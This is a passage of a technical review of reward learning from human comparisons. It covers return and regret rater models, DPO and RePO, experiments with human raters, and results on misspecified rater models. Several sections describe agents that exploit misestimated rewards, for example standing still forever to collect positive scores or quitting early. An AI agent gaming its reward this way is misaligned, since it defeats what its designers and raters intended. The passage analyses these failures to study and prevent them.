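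- **Luck:** Show the same reply followed by different reactions from the user, and include the reaction in what the rater judges. A return rater prefers the exchange that turned out well, while a regret rater is indifferent if the reaction was a matter of chance.

Ordinary preference data compare replies to the same starting prompt and end with the reply, so they contain no evidence about the starting state or luck. If the conversations continued, the data may contain evidence about the final state, but only if researchers can measure how good each continuation was likely to be.

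### One token at a time

A language model produces a reply as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Knox and colleagues treat the whole reply as one action, because the user sees only the finished text. We can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Adding a token then has only one possible result, and there is no discounting.

For this setting, the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues shows that

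τ log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s') − V*(s),

where V* is the optimal value under the penalised objective. This is the reward of the token plus potential shaping with Φ = V*, so the total over a whole reply is the return minus V* of the prompt, which is the same for both replies. So DPO can fit any reward on individual tokens, and the scores it learns are optimal advantages.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies: token A then C, token A then D, or token B alone. The reference model gives each available token equal probability at each step, τ = 1, and the only reward is 1, for producing C.

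| Reply | Return | Score of first token | Score of second token | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
| B | 0 | −0.36 | None | −0.36 |

Each total is the reply's return minus 0.36, so the totals fit every comparison of finished replies. A has a positive score even though its reward is zero, because it makes C possible. The token scores therefore show how useful each token is under the best policy, not which tokens the rater rewards.

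Rafailov and colleagues looked at such scores in a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In a correct summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary and the level of the position. The model's scores dropped at the false details and changed little elsewhere, even though raters had only compared whole summaries. They call for a larger study, since this evidence comes from a few examples.

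### Regret-based Preference Optimization

The cancellation fails if raters compare unfinished text. In the table, A alone and B both have a return of 0, so a return rater is indifferent between them. But their scores differ by 0.62, the value of the state after A, so DPO predicts that the rater will pick A 65% of the time.

This case matters for models that reason in several steps, where raters or programs may judge an incomplete solution. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, describe every reward function that has a given optimal policy π* under the penalty:

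r(s,a) = τ log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + b(s) − γE[b(s')],

where b is any function of the text so far. The terms in b are potential shaping with Φ = −b, and b(s) is the optimal value of state s. In the one-step setting, b is just the free number for each prompt. In a longer task, the return of an unfinished solution includes b of its last state, so a learner that assumes return must estimate b or fix it by convention.

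Regret avoids this. Kim and colleagues define it as V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a), where μ is the policy that produced the text. Both terms contain b(s), so it cancels and leaves

−τ[log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − D],

where D measures how far μ will depart from π* in later steps. This adapts Cho and colleagues' policy-labelled score to a penalty relative to a reference model. The answers still don't reveal b, but a learner that fits regret never needs it. This helps only if raters really judge by regret, because a return rater's answers about unfinished text do depend on b.

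Kim and colleagues' method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), estimates D from the rest of the recorded text. It needs the probability the original model gave each token. If these probabilities are missing, a simpler version assumes the original model was certain to produce the recorded text.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on two datasets. One had about 16,000 pairs of replies to general prompts, ranked by GPT-5-mini. The other had more than 60,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. The baselines included DPO and Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labeled good or bad. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark and win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

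| Method | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | MATH, 1.7B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.4% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| KTO | 30.4% | 63.9% | 54.4% | 67.4% |
| RePO | 27.1% | 60.1% | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| RePO without policy labels | 26.6% | 59.9% | 54.8% | 65.7% |

RePO outperformed DPO in every column, but KTO outperformed RePO on Arena-Hard at both sizes and on MATH at the larger size. When the researchers repeated the mathematics tests with five random seeds, KTO also led RePO on MATH at the smaller size, by 54.0% to 52.6%. At that size, RePO led on Minerva, a harder set of problems, by 20.5% to 16.4%.

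Kim and colleagues also tested unfinished solutions directly by cutting the last 16 to 80 tokens from correct solutions and adding pairs in which the complete version was preferred. With the smaller model, this raised DPO's accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark of school mathematics from 72.6% to 77.7%. RePO's accuracy hardly changed, going from 80.5% to 80.3%. Kim and colleagues conclude that RePO favours complete solutions even without the extra data.

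These results are weak evidence for the regret reading. The labels came from an AI judge and an answer checker, so they don't show how people judge. In the main experiments, both replies answered the same prompt and ran to the end, so b cancels for DPO as well and can't explain RePO's lead. The lead may come from the term D or from tuning. For the mathematics tests, Kim and colleagues tuned only RePO's settings and gave it a learning rate ten times that of the baselines.

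## Which rater model do people follow?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated raters, so they show what a rater model implies but not whether people follow it. Knox and colleagues tested that with human raters. They taught the raters a reward function, because computing return or regret requires a known one.

### The delivery task

The raters watched a van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the episode. Each move costs 1, or 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. After driving the van on practice maps, each rater compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, mostly three moves long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

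In this task, bad moves are easy to spot, but the best route is hard to work out from most cells. The researchers chose this deliberately. It makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that raters recognise optimal behaviour.

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded 58 who did badly on a test of how the task works, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 raters and 1,812 comparisons. Both models predict that raters avoid sheep, so the second filter doesn't obviously favour either. But the results describe only attentive people who understood the task.

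### How well each model predicts the answers

Knox and colleagues measured each model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual answer. They fitted the scale of the reward on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating through ten splits. They also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the return, the value of the start state and the value of the end state. The table shows the weights relative to the weight on return.

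| Model | Start value | Return | End value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Return | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret, sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

The regret model predicts people better than the return model, but neither predicts them well. The return model's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 54% for the actual answer, and the regret model's to 56%. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because any model's loss on an answer of "same" is at least 0.693. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, which probably makes the gap between them larger than it would be for random pairs.

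The regret model overstates how much raters count the start value. In the fitted weights, raters counted the end value almost as much as the return, as the model requires, but the start value only about half as much. This places them about midway between the regret model and the bootstrapped return with optimal values, which ignores the start value. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, improved none of the models.

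Another test doesn't depend on the form of the raters' errors. Knox and colleagues grouped the pairs in which the first segment's return was exactly 1 lower than the second's, and separately those in which it was 2 lower. If raters judged by return alone, they would choose the first segment at the same rate for every pair in a group. Instead, they chose a segment more often when its position improved more from start to end than the other segment's did. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups, with p < 0.0001.

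A later study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provides a partial replication through its control groups, which received no instruction on how to judge. The table shows how often these raters' answers matched those of a noiseless rater who follows each model.

| Control group | Raters | Match with return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery task, first group | 10 | 54% | 69% |
| Delivery task, second group | 9 | 55% | 70% |
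| Spaceship task with different rewards | 10 | 60% | 73% |

Most of these segments were random moves, so the result doesn't depend on choosing pairs that separate the models. The instructions had also taught these raters what a segment's return was, which might have pushed them towards the return model. But both segments in each pair began in the same state, so the start value cancelled. The replication is therefore evidence only that the end value matters, and the evidence for the half weight on the start value still comes from the original dataset.

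### Policies learned from people's answers

Predicting people better might make little difference to the learned policy. Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 answers into training sets of different sizes, then learned and tested reward functions as in their simulations. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average return was almost always slightly higher. With 18 to 91 answers, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. The difference in returns was statistically significant except in the smallest sets.

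These results include the early-ending segments that help set the return model's zero point. Without them, the return model's policy scored −12.7, far below the 0 of a random policy, while the regret model's scored 0.999. In this task, then, the choice of rater model made little difference when there were many answers and the pairs included these segments, but a large difference when the pairs left them out.

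The researchers also tested the learned reward functions on 100 other maps with the same rewards. The two models did about equally well at some sample sizes, and the regret model did better at the rest. With about 90 or 360 answers, the return model failed to reach near-optimal performance roughly twice as often as the regret model.

### Decisions or outcomes?

Every move in the delivery task has only one possible outcome. Negated regret therefore equals the change in expected return, so the data can't show whether raters judge the quality of decisions or their outcomes.

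Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated regret from the change in expected return by adding tunnels to the grid. A tunnel sends the van to a randomly chosen tunnel at no cost. Entering one is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, wherever the van comes out. Ten raters who were asked only which path they preferred gave answers that matched the change in expected return 68% of the time and regret 66% of the time. With at most 500 answers from ten people, the difference is too small to favour either model. The evidence that people look beyond the return within a segment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they ignore luck.

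### Three ways to change how raters judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues were mainly interested in whether a designer can make raters follow the model that the learner assumes. In a study revised in April 2026, they tried three methods:

- **Displaying the quantity.** The screen showed each segment's return or regret, without telling raters to use it. This is only a proof of concept, because computing these numbers requires the reward function that the learner is trying to find.
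- **Training.** Raters learned to calculate the quantity, practised on twelve pairs with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs.
- **Rewording the question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table gives the percentage of answers that match a noiseless rater who follows the target model.

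| Method | Target | Raters, treated/control | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Return | 39/42 | 49% | 75% |
| Display | Regret | 43/42 | 56% | 76% |
| Training | Return | 10/10 | 54% | 76% |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a new task | Return | 10/10 | 60% | 86% |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10/10 | 73% | 73% |
| Question | Return | 9/9 | 55% | 65% |
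| Question | Regret | 9/9 | 70% | 69% |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 68% | 69% |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 66% | 61% |

All four methods aimed at return had a statistically significant effect. Of those aimed at regret, only displaying regret and training on the same task did. This may be partly because raters already leaned towards regret, which left less room for improvement.

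The training results measure how well people follow an explicit rule. After return training, for example, the question was which path had the "highest score so far", the name raters had learned for return. Even so, about a quarter of the answers on the original task didn't match the rule, so specifying the score precisely doesn't remove the rater's errors.

Training might also have worked by teaching people the rewards better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue against this explanation because better knowledge of the rewards should improve the fit to both models. After return training, though, people's answers fit the regret model worse than the control group's did. Better understanding may still have played some part in the effect of regret training. The researchers excluded only 1 of 11 people in that group for failing the comprehension and attention checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each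 of the other two groups.

### When training doesn't carry over

A designer who wants to train raters usually doesn't know the reward function for the real task, so the training has to use a different one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this situation by training raters on the delivery task and then asking them to judge a spaceship travelling to Earth. The new task had a different-looking map and different rewards. For example, each move gave a reward of −5, or −15 in an asteroid field.

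Return training carried over to the new task, but regret training had no measurable effect on the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to compute and the raters also had to learn a second task. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated their ability to work out regret at 4.6, while the return group rated their ability to work out return at 6.0. The regret group also found it harder to focus than the return group did, but their average difficulty rating was only 2.4, where 1 means "very easy" and 7 "very difficult". These ratings are better evidence that regret is hard to calculate than that the raters were exhausted. The researchers suggest training people to judge regret by intuition instead, since the control groups already tended to do so.

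Getting raters to follow a model also doesn't guarantee a better reward function. After return training on the original task, raters' answers matched the return model much more closely, but the reward functions learned from them produced near-optimal behaviour less often than the control group's. The random segments included too few pairs that could reveal the zero point, and performance improved when the researchers added 50 simulated answers about such pairs. On the spaceship task, regret training didn't change the answers, but the learned reward functions were still somewhat better than the control group's, which the match percentages don't explain.

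### Rewording the question

Changing one sentence takes much less effort than training people. Asking about immediate outcomes moved raters towards return by about ten percentage points, while asking about decision-making had no clear effect. The researchers chose both wordings by ranking candidates among themselves, so other wordings may work better.

The tunnel experiment also shows that a question can have unintended effects. To encourage raters to judge by change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers fitted that model only slightly better than the control group's, but they fitted the regret model significantly better. The question that explicitly mentioned decision-making had no significant effect on the fit to either measure of regret. Designers therefore need to test a question's wording on people before assuming it produces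 the intended kind of judgment.

### Is it legitimate to change how raters judge?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend these methods by arguing that they change how the rater expresses their reward function, not the function itself. The question "Which path do you prefer?" doesn't specify whether to judge what happened or how well the agent acted. If one rater judges the first and another the second, a learner that assumes a single model will misinterpret one of them. A more specific question removes this ambiguity, which the designer created.

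The experiments can't test whether the reward function stays the same, because the researchers assigned it. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to teach a method without also teaching a goal. Practice with feedback requires someone to decide which answers are correct, and for regret that means deciding which actions are best. If the practice task resembles the real one, raters may learn the designer's goals along with the method. A very different practice task reduces this risk, but regret training failed to change raters' answers when the tasks differed that much.

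On a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", people trained on the delivery task rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3 and with the return rule at 4.2. Someone who follows the return rule while doubting it still provides usable evidence about the rewards within a segment. But their answer does not necessarily show that they approve of the behaviour, since they might have preferred the other segment if allowed to consider what came next.

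This suggests asking raters different questions for different purposes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting several datasets, each with its own rater model. For example, return comparisons show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret comparisons show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner can use both facts if it knows which question produced each answer, but the answers seem contradictory if they are pooled without that information.

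### Do comparisons measure a fixed reward?

The raters in these experiments had all learned the same rewards, but their answers depended on the question and the display. Comparisons therefore don't directly measure a reward function, even when it is fixed. A rater model needs to include the wording of the question, along with the score and the error rule.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues connect this to a view of human feedback as survey measurement, which D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth developed in 2026. They also cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. The format of the question also matters. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that choosing between pairs of items and ranking the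 whole list would reveal the same preferences in a fully rational person, but rarely do in practice because people are sensitive to order and framing.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that for some questions no preference exists until someone asks. People may answer without holding any opinion, or construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. Two people can also apply the word "helpful" consistently but mean different things by it. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, because each person would give the same answer again.

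The evidence comes from two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, a rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion. Because they chose only inconsistent cases, the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is. In the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 15 points or less in 71%.

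This evidence concerns the wording of the items, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the wording of the question. It also concerns ratings, which may be less stable than comparisons. Someone who rates more generously on one day than another could still rank every pair the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one reply is clearly better, and they direct their criticism mainly at judgments about values and harm.

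*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how stable people's comparisons are. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

Inconsistent answers alone don't refute the idea of a fixed reward. If a rater picks the better reply 80% of the time, the ordinary noise model predicts that they will give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the 68% rate. Boltzmann noise also predicts that answers are more repeatable when the gap in reward between the replies is larger.

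Errors that depend on irrelevant features are harder to reconcile with that idea. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the rate can measure a weak preference. But if the choice depends on the wording or the order on the screen, the learner may treat those features as part of what the person values. They also report that the less consistent half of the harm raters gave scores that averaged about 13 points lower, and that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as a bias that averaging can't remove. Part of the pattern could instead come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

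Ghafouri and colleagues argue that an error model with separate parameters for each rater and item, added to absorb these effects, would still treat an answer with no opinion behind it as a noisy measurement of an opinion. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting answers by consistency produces better reward models.

The identification theorems assume that a true reward function exists and that a known rule connects it to the answers. A designer can check part of this assumption by repeating a small share of the pairs, some with the same wording and some with the question or the order changed. If agreement falls only when the wording changes, the learner needs a different rater model for each wording. If identical questions get answers close to 50:50, the rater may be indifferent or may have no opinion, and the learner can't distinguish the two from choice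 rates alone.

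## What is learned when the assumed rater model is wrong?

Most systems that learn from comparisons assume that raters judge by return, but the people in the delivery experiments judged more by regret. Knox and colleagues worked out what a system learns in that case and found the mistake fairly harmless, which they suggest is why the usual method works so well. Some other wrong assumptions about raters do much more damage.

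### Advantage mistaken for reward

A learner that assumes the rater judges segments by return looks for a number for each move such that the sums along segments explain the rater's choices. These numbers need not be rewards. If the rater judges by regret, they are the optimal advantages, A*, so with enough data the learner recovers A* and treats it as a reward function.

Knox and colleagues prove that using the optimal advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policies. Their theorem covers any reward function for which the highest reward available in every state is zero. The best possible return from every state is then zero, as it was when the sloping corridor's advantages served as rewards. Q* therefore equals the reward for any discount factor, and the optimal actions are those with zero reward. The optimal advantage meets this condition, and the actions with zero advantage are the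 ones that were optimal under the true reward.

Mistaking the advantage function for the reward even speeds up training, because the advantage gives the agent immediate feedback on every move. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 grid tasks with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Agents learned fastest from the exact optimal advantage, more slowly from an advantage function estimated from 100,000 noiseless regret comparisons, and slowest from the true reward.

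Marklund and Van Roy extend the result to raters who don't know the best policy. If the rater judges each action against what some other policy π would achieve, the score is the advantage A^π. A^π is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V^π, so using A^π as the reward lowers every policy's value from a given state by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

Here, treating the advantage as a reward is better than taking the action with the highest advantage in each state. Take the flat two-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, and suppose the rater's standard is an agent that never leaves and so has a value of −10. Leaving then has an advantage of 9, and every other move has an advantage of 0. Since all moves in the far cell are tied at 0, an agent that picks the highest advantage has no reason to leave that cell. An agent that plans ahead with the advantages as rewards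 will move toward the exit, because that leads to the 9.

### Loops that keep an agent in or drive it out

The theorem requires the best action in every state to score exactly zero, which is rarely true of estimated scores. If the two segments in each pair have the same length, adding a constant to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the comparisons, so the data can't determine the maximum score.

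Suppose there is no discounting and each move in the two-cell corridor earns −1. The optimal advantages are 0 for leaving and for approaching the exit, −2 for stepping back and −1 for standing still. If the learner's estimates are all 1.2 too high, standing still has an estimated value of 0.2. An agent that treats the estimates as rewards therefore earns 0.2 per step by standing still and never leaves, but one that takes the highest-scoring action in each cell still walks out.

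Errors in the other direction can make an agent quit too early. Suppose each move earns +1 instead, so the agent should stay inside, and γ = 0.999. Leaving then has an advantage of −999, and the other moves have an advantage of 0. A regret rater almost never prefers leaving, so the learner can tell from the answers that leaving is bad but not how bad, and it might assign leaving −8. If it also assigns −0.1 to each of the other moves, staying inside forever has a discounted total of −100, which is worse than −8, so the agent leaves.

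Knox and colleagues trace both failures to loops, segments that start and end in the same state. In an undiscounted, deterministic task, an agent can repeat a loop with positive total reward forever, so it never finishes. If every loop has negative total reward, continuing to loop keeps lowering the agent's total, so it ends the episode if it can. Either bias can conflict with what the rater wanted.

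Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons, segments of one or two moves, and raters with and without noise. In a third of the grids, the right policy was never to finish. Using the estimates as rewards performed differently from acting greedily on them in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop predicted which approach did better, and in the other two both were near-optimal. But they don't know what determines the sign, so a designer can't tell in advance which way an agent will be biased.

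One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state. In the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two approaches. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because if the rater judged by return, the subtraction could change which policies are optimal.

Their preferred remedy, which works under either rater model, is to include the early-ending segments described earlier, with zero-reward moves after the exit. A regret rater is indifferent between "approach, then leave" and "leave, then do nothing", since neither contains a mistake. If the estimates are too high by c, the first segment scores 2c and the second scores c, so only c = 0 matches the rater's indifference. In tests on 30 grids, adding these moves brought the highest score in each state closer to zero, but not to zero. Without them, the learned function performed poorly when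 used as a reward.

### Which mismatches are safe?

Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways a rater might judge with three assumptions a learner might make about how the rater judges. The table shows whether unlimited data lead to a reward function that agrees with the rater's preferences. The results for raters who judge by regret apply when the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

| The rater judges by | Learner assumes return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
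|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The last column has the best results because the bootstrapped-return model contains the others as special cases. If the rater judges by return, the learner can set the values V to zero. If the rater judges by regret, the learner can set V to zero and use the advantages as rewards. But the learner also has to estimate V, which took thousands of comparisons even on a small grid.

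Every learner in the third row fails when the rater's beliefs are wrong. The regret rater who believes there is a second door sees no mistake in pushing against the far wall, so an agent that treats the advantages as rewards can push forever without penalty.

A learner that assumes the rater judges by return can also fail when the rater judges by bootstrapped return. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, one action earns 0 and another earns 0.5. But in the pair the rater sees, the worse action ends in a state the rater values at 1, and the better action ends in a state the rater values at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks the worse action 82% of the time. If the dataset contains enough pairs like this, the learner ranks the worse action higher, even if the rater's values are correct.

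A learner can safely ignore the future when the rater compares by regret, but not when the rater compares by bootstrapped return, because regret also subtracts the value of the starting state. Suppose leaving the two-cell corridor earns a prize of 10, every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. The cell near the exit is then worth 10 and the far cell 9. If the rater compares single moves by bootstrapped return, standing still in the far cell scores −1 + 9 = 8. A learner that treats this score as a reward trains an agent to stand still and collect 8 at every step. Under regret, the same move scores 8 − 9 = −1, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

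The human data fall between these two models, because raters gave the start value only about half weight. With the weights Knox and colleagues fitted to the delivery task, standing still in the far cell would score about 2.7, still enough to keep the agent inside. They saw no such failure when they learned a reward from people's answers with early-ending segments included. One possible reason is that their reward was a weighted sum of features such as coins and roadblocks, which can't represent how close the van is to its destination, though a neural network could.

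### A return rater and a regret learner

Regret fits people better than return does, but Marklund and Van Roy show that it is unsafe to assume regret when the rater judges by return. Their task has two states, good and bad, and in each the agent can stay or move to the other.

| State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stay | −0.1 |
| Good | Move | 0 |
| Bad | Stay | −1 |
| Bad | Move | −1 |

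The agent should stay in the good state, where staying gives a reward of −0.1 per step. But a rater who judges by return and compares single steps slightly prefers moving, which gives a reward of 0. A learner that assumes the rater judges by regret therefore concludes that moving is optimal. The agent then moves to the bad state, where either action gives a reward of −1, and its average reward is at most −0.5 per step.

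A designer can notice that the data conflict with the assumed rater model by comparing predicted and actual choice rates, but only if the dataset includes comparisons between different states. With β = 1, the rater prefers moving out of the good state to either action in the bad state 73% of the time. Under the regret model, each state has an action with zero regret, so the learner has to predict 50% for at least one of these pairs.

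### A general definition of robustness

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a definition that covers all these cases. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the process that produces the data. Each takes a reward function and returns data. If the true reward is R, the learner sees g(R) and looks for a reward function that gives the same data under f.

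The definition also needs a standard for when two reward functions are equivalent, such as having the same optimal policies or ranking all policies identically. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if f and g differ and three conditions hold:

- **Correct inference:** if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- **Adequacy:** if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
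- **Coverage:** f can reproduce any data that g can produce.

Skalse and Abate prove that an adequate assumed model f is robust to the rater's actual model g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that maps each reward function to an equivalent one. If f is robust, then by coverage each R has some R' with f(R') = g(R). Correct inference makes R' equivalent to R, so we can set t(R) = R'. Conversely, suppose g has this form and f(R₁) = g(R₂). Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so by adequacy R₁ is equivalent to t(R₂) and therefore to R₂, which means inference is correct.

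Skalse and Abate work out the definition's consequences for demonstrations, but it applies to any data source. For comparisons, it explains the mismatches above. A regret rater with reward R answers exactly like a return rater with reward A*, and A* ranks all policies in the same order as R. The return model is therefore robust to regret choices if the comparisons fix the zero point. With equal-length segments, the return model isn't adequate, which is how the harmful loops arise. The regret model isn't robust to return choices because it lacks coverage. In the two-state task, it can't reproduce the return rater's answers.

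For demonstrations, the results depend heavily on what the learner assumes about the demonstrator.

| Assumed demonstrator | Errors that keep the optimal policies | Errors that keep the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Maximises return plus a bonus for unpredictability | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |
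| Always optimal | None | None |

The result for a wrong β also holds for Boltzmann comparisons, because a wrong β only rescales the learned reward or advantage. The broad tolerance in the first row also applies to regret raters who compare actions in the same state. If the rater favours the better action more than half the time, and the Boltzmann formula can reproduce the choice rates, the learner finds the best action even if the errors have another form.

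With return raters, the learner has no such protection, because it has to add up rewards and so needs the sizes of the gaps between them. In the earlier gamble example, failing to account for a 10% rate of random answers made a good gamble look bad.

### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

Skalse and Abate also prove that a model unaffected by potential shaping can't be robust to a wrong discount factor, except in tasks where actions have no effect, and that a model unaffected by successor redistribution can't be robust to wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that in either case, however small the mistake, the learned reward can be at a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which is typical of two unrelated reward functions.

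They explain the effect of a wrong discount factor with a choice between a direct route and a detour. Suppose the direct route earns 1 and both legs of the detour earn 0. The rater discounts at 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. Rewards of −890 for the first leg and 1,000 for the second also fit the rater's answers, because under the assumed discount factor the detour is worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0. If someone later uses these rewards with the correct discount factor, the detour is worth 10 and the agent takes it.

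An agent that plans with 0.89 in the same environment would still choose the direct route, because the two mistakes cancel. The theorem is about whether the reward function itself is right, so it matters most when a designer uses the reward without the assumptions that produced it.

For transition probabilities, their example is a grid where an agent that tries to go right may slip diagonally, landing to the right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step to the left. Another could give −1 for a step straight right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both. If the agent never slips, the first function rewards going right and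 the second rewards going left.

Neither shaping nor redistribution changes regret comparisons, so both results apply to them. The detour example shows that return comparisons of whole trajectories have the problem with the discount factor γ. But a return rater who sees where the agent landed reveals the reward for each outcome, so the slippery grid causes no problem. Return comparisons of single moves also determine rewards up to a constant without any assumption about γ, although the agent still needs the right γ to plan.

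### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

The 2024 paper also proves that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, behaviour that differs very slightly from the model's prediction can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in nearly the opposite order to the true one.

If X scores 0.01 more than Y, a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 picks X 50.25% of the time. If X scores 0.01 less, the rater picks it 49.75% of the time. A slight tendency to pick the option on the left could turn one rate into the other and reverse the learned preference. Excluding reward functions with small values doesn't prevent this, because a reward function with large values can still consist mostly of potential shaping, with only a tiny part that affects behaviour.

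A rater with a weak preference loses little by getting the other option, but an agent that maximises reward will choose the higher-reward option whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. Training a language model with a penalty for moving away from a reference model weakens this effect, because a small gap in reward then changes the model's behaviour only slightly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also prove a negative theorem. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This demonstrator differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset. In their example, the demonstrator is a billion times more likely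 than the model predicts to choose actions in one such interval, but only for an extreme range of reward functions. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match a dataset so precisely.

They then assume that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. This condition, called strong log-concavity, must hold for both the model and the demonstrator. It excludes cases where raising a reward parameter first makes an action less popular and then more popular. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

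(2/c) × average divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the model's,

where the divergence is Kullback–Leibler. Any improvement in the model of the person therefore tightens the guarantee on the reward.

Hong and colleagues study demonstrations, but their condition also helps show which comparisons are sensitive to a wrong model. For one pair with choice rate P and β = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%. If a quirk the model omits lowers a rate from 50% to 49%, the inferred reward gap changes by 0.04. If it lowers a rate from 98% to 97%, the gap changes by 0.42. Close comparisons therefore measure the size of the gap more reliably, although a smaller quirk can reverse its sign. In a regret model, the curvature condition may also fail because the optimal policy can switch as the reward parameters change.

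Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators who underestimated chance, put too much weight on the near future, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. In every setting, the error in the inferred reward fell as the learner's model came closer to the demonstrators' behaviour.

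These results seem to contradict the theorem about discount factors, since Hong and colleagues also bound the effect of a wrong discount factor by the size of the mistake. The results differ because the learners consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function best fits the data, and in their experiments the unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the learner couldn't arrive at rewards of −890 and 1,000 that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that a unique fit is rare, and that two reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders even when the distance between their parameters is small. But they agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their own negative results, if the true reward is among those that remain.

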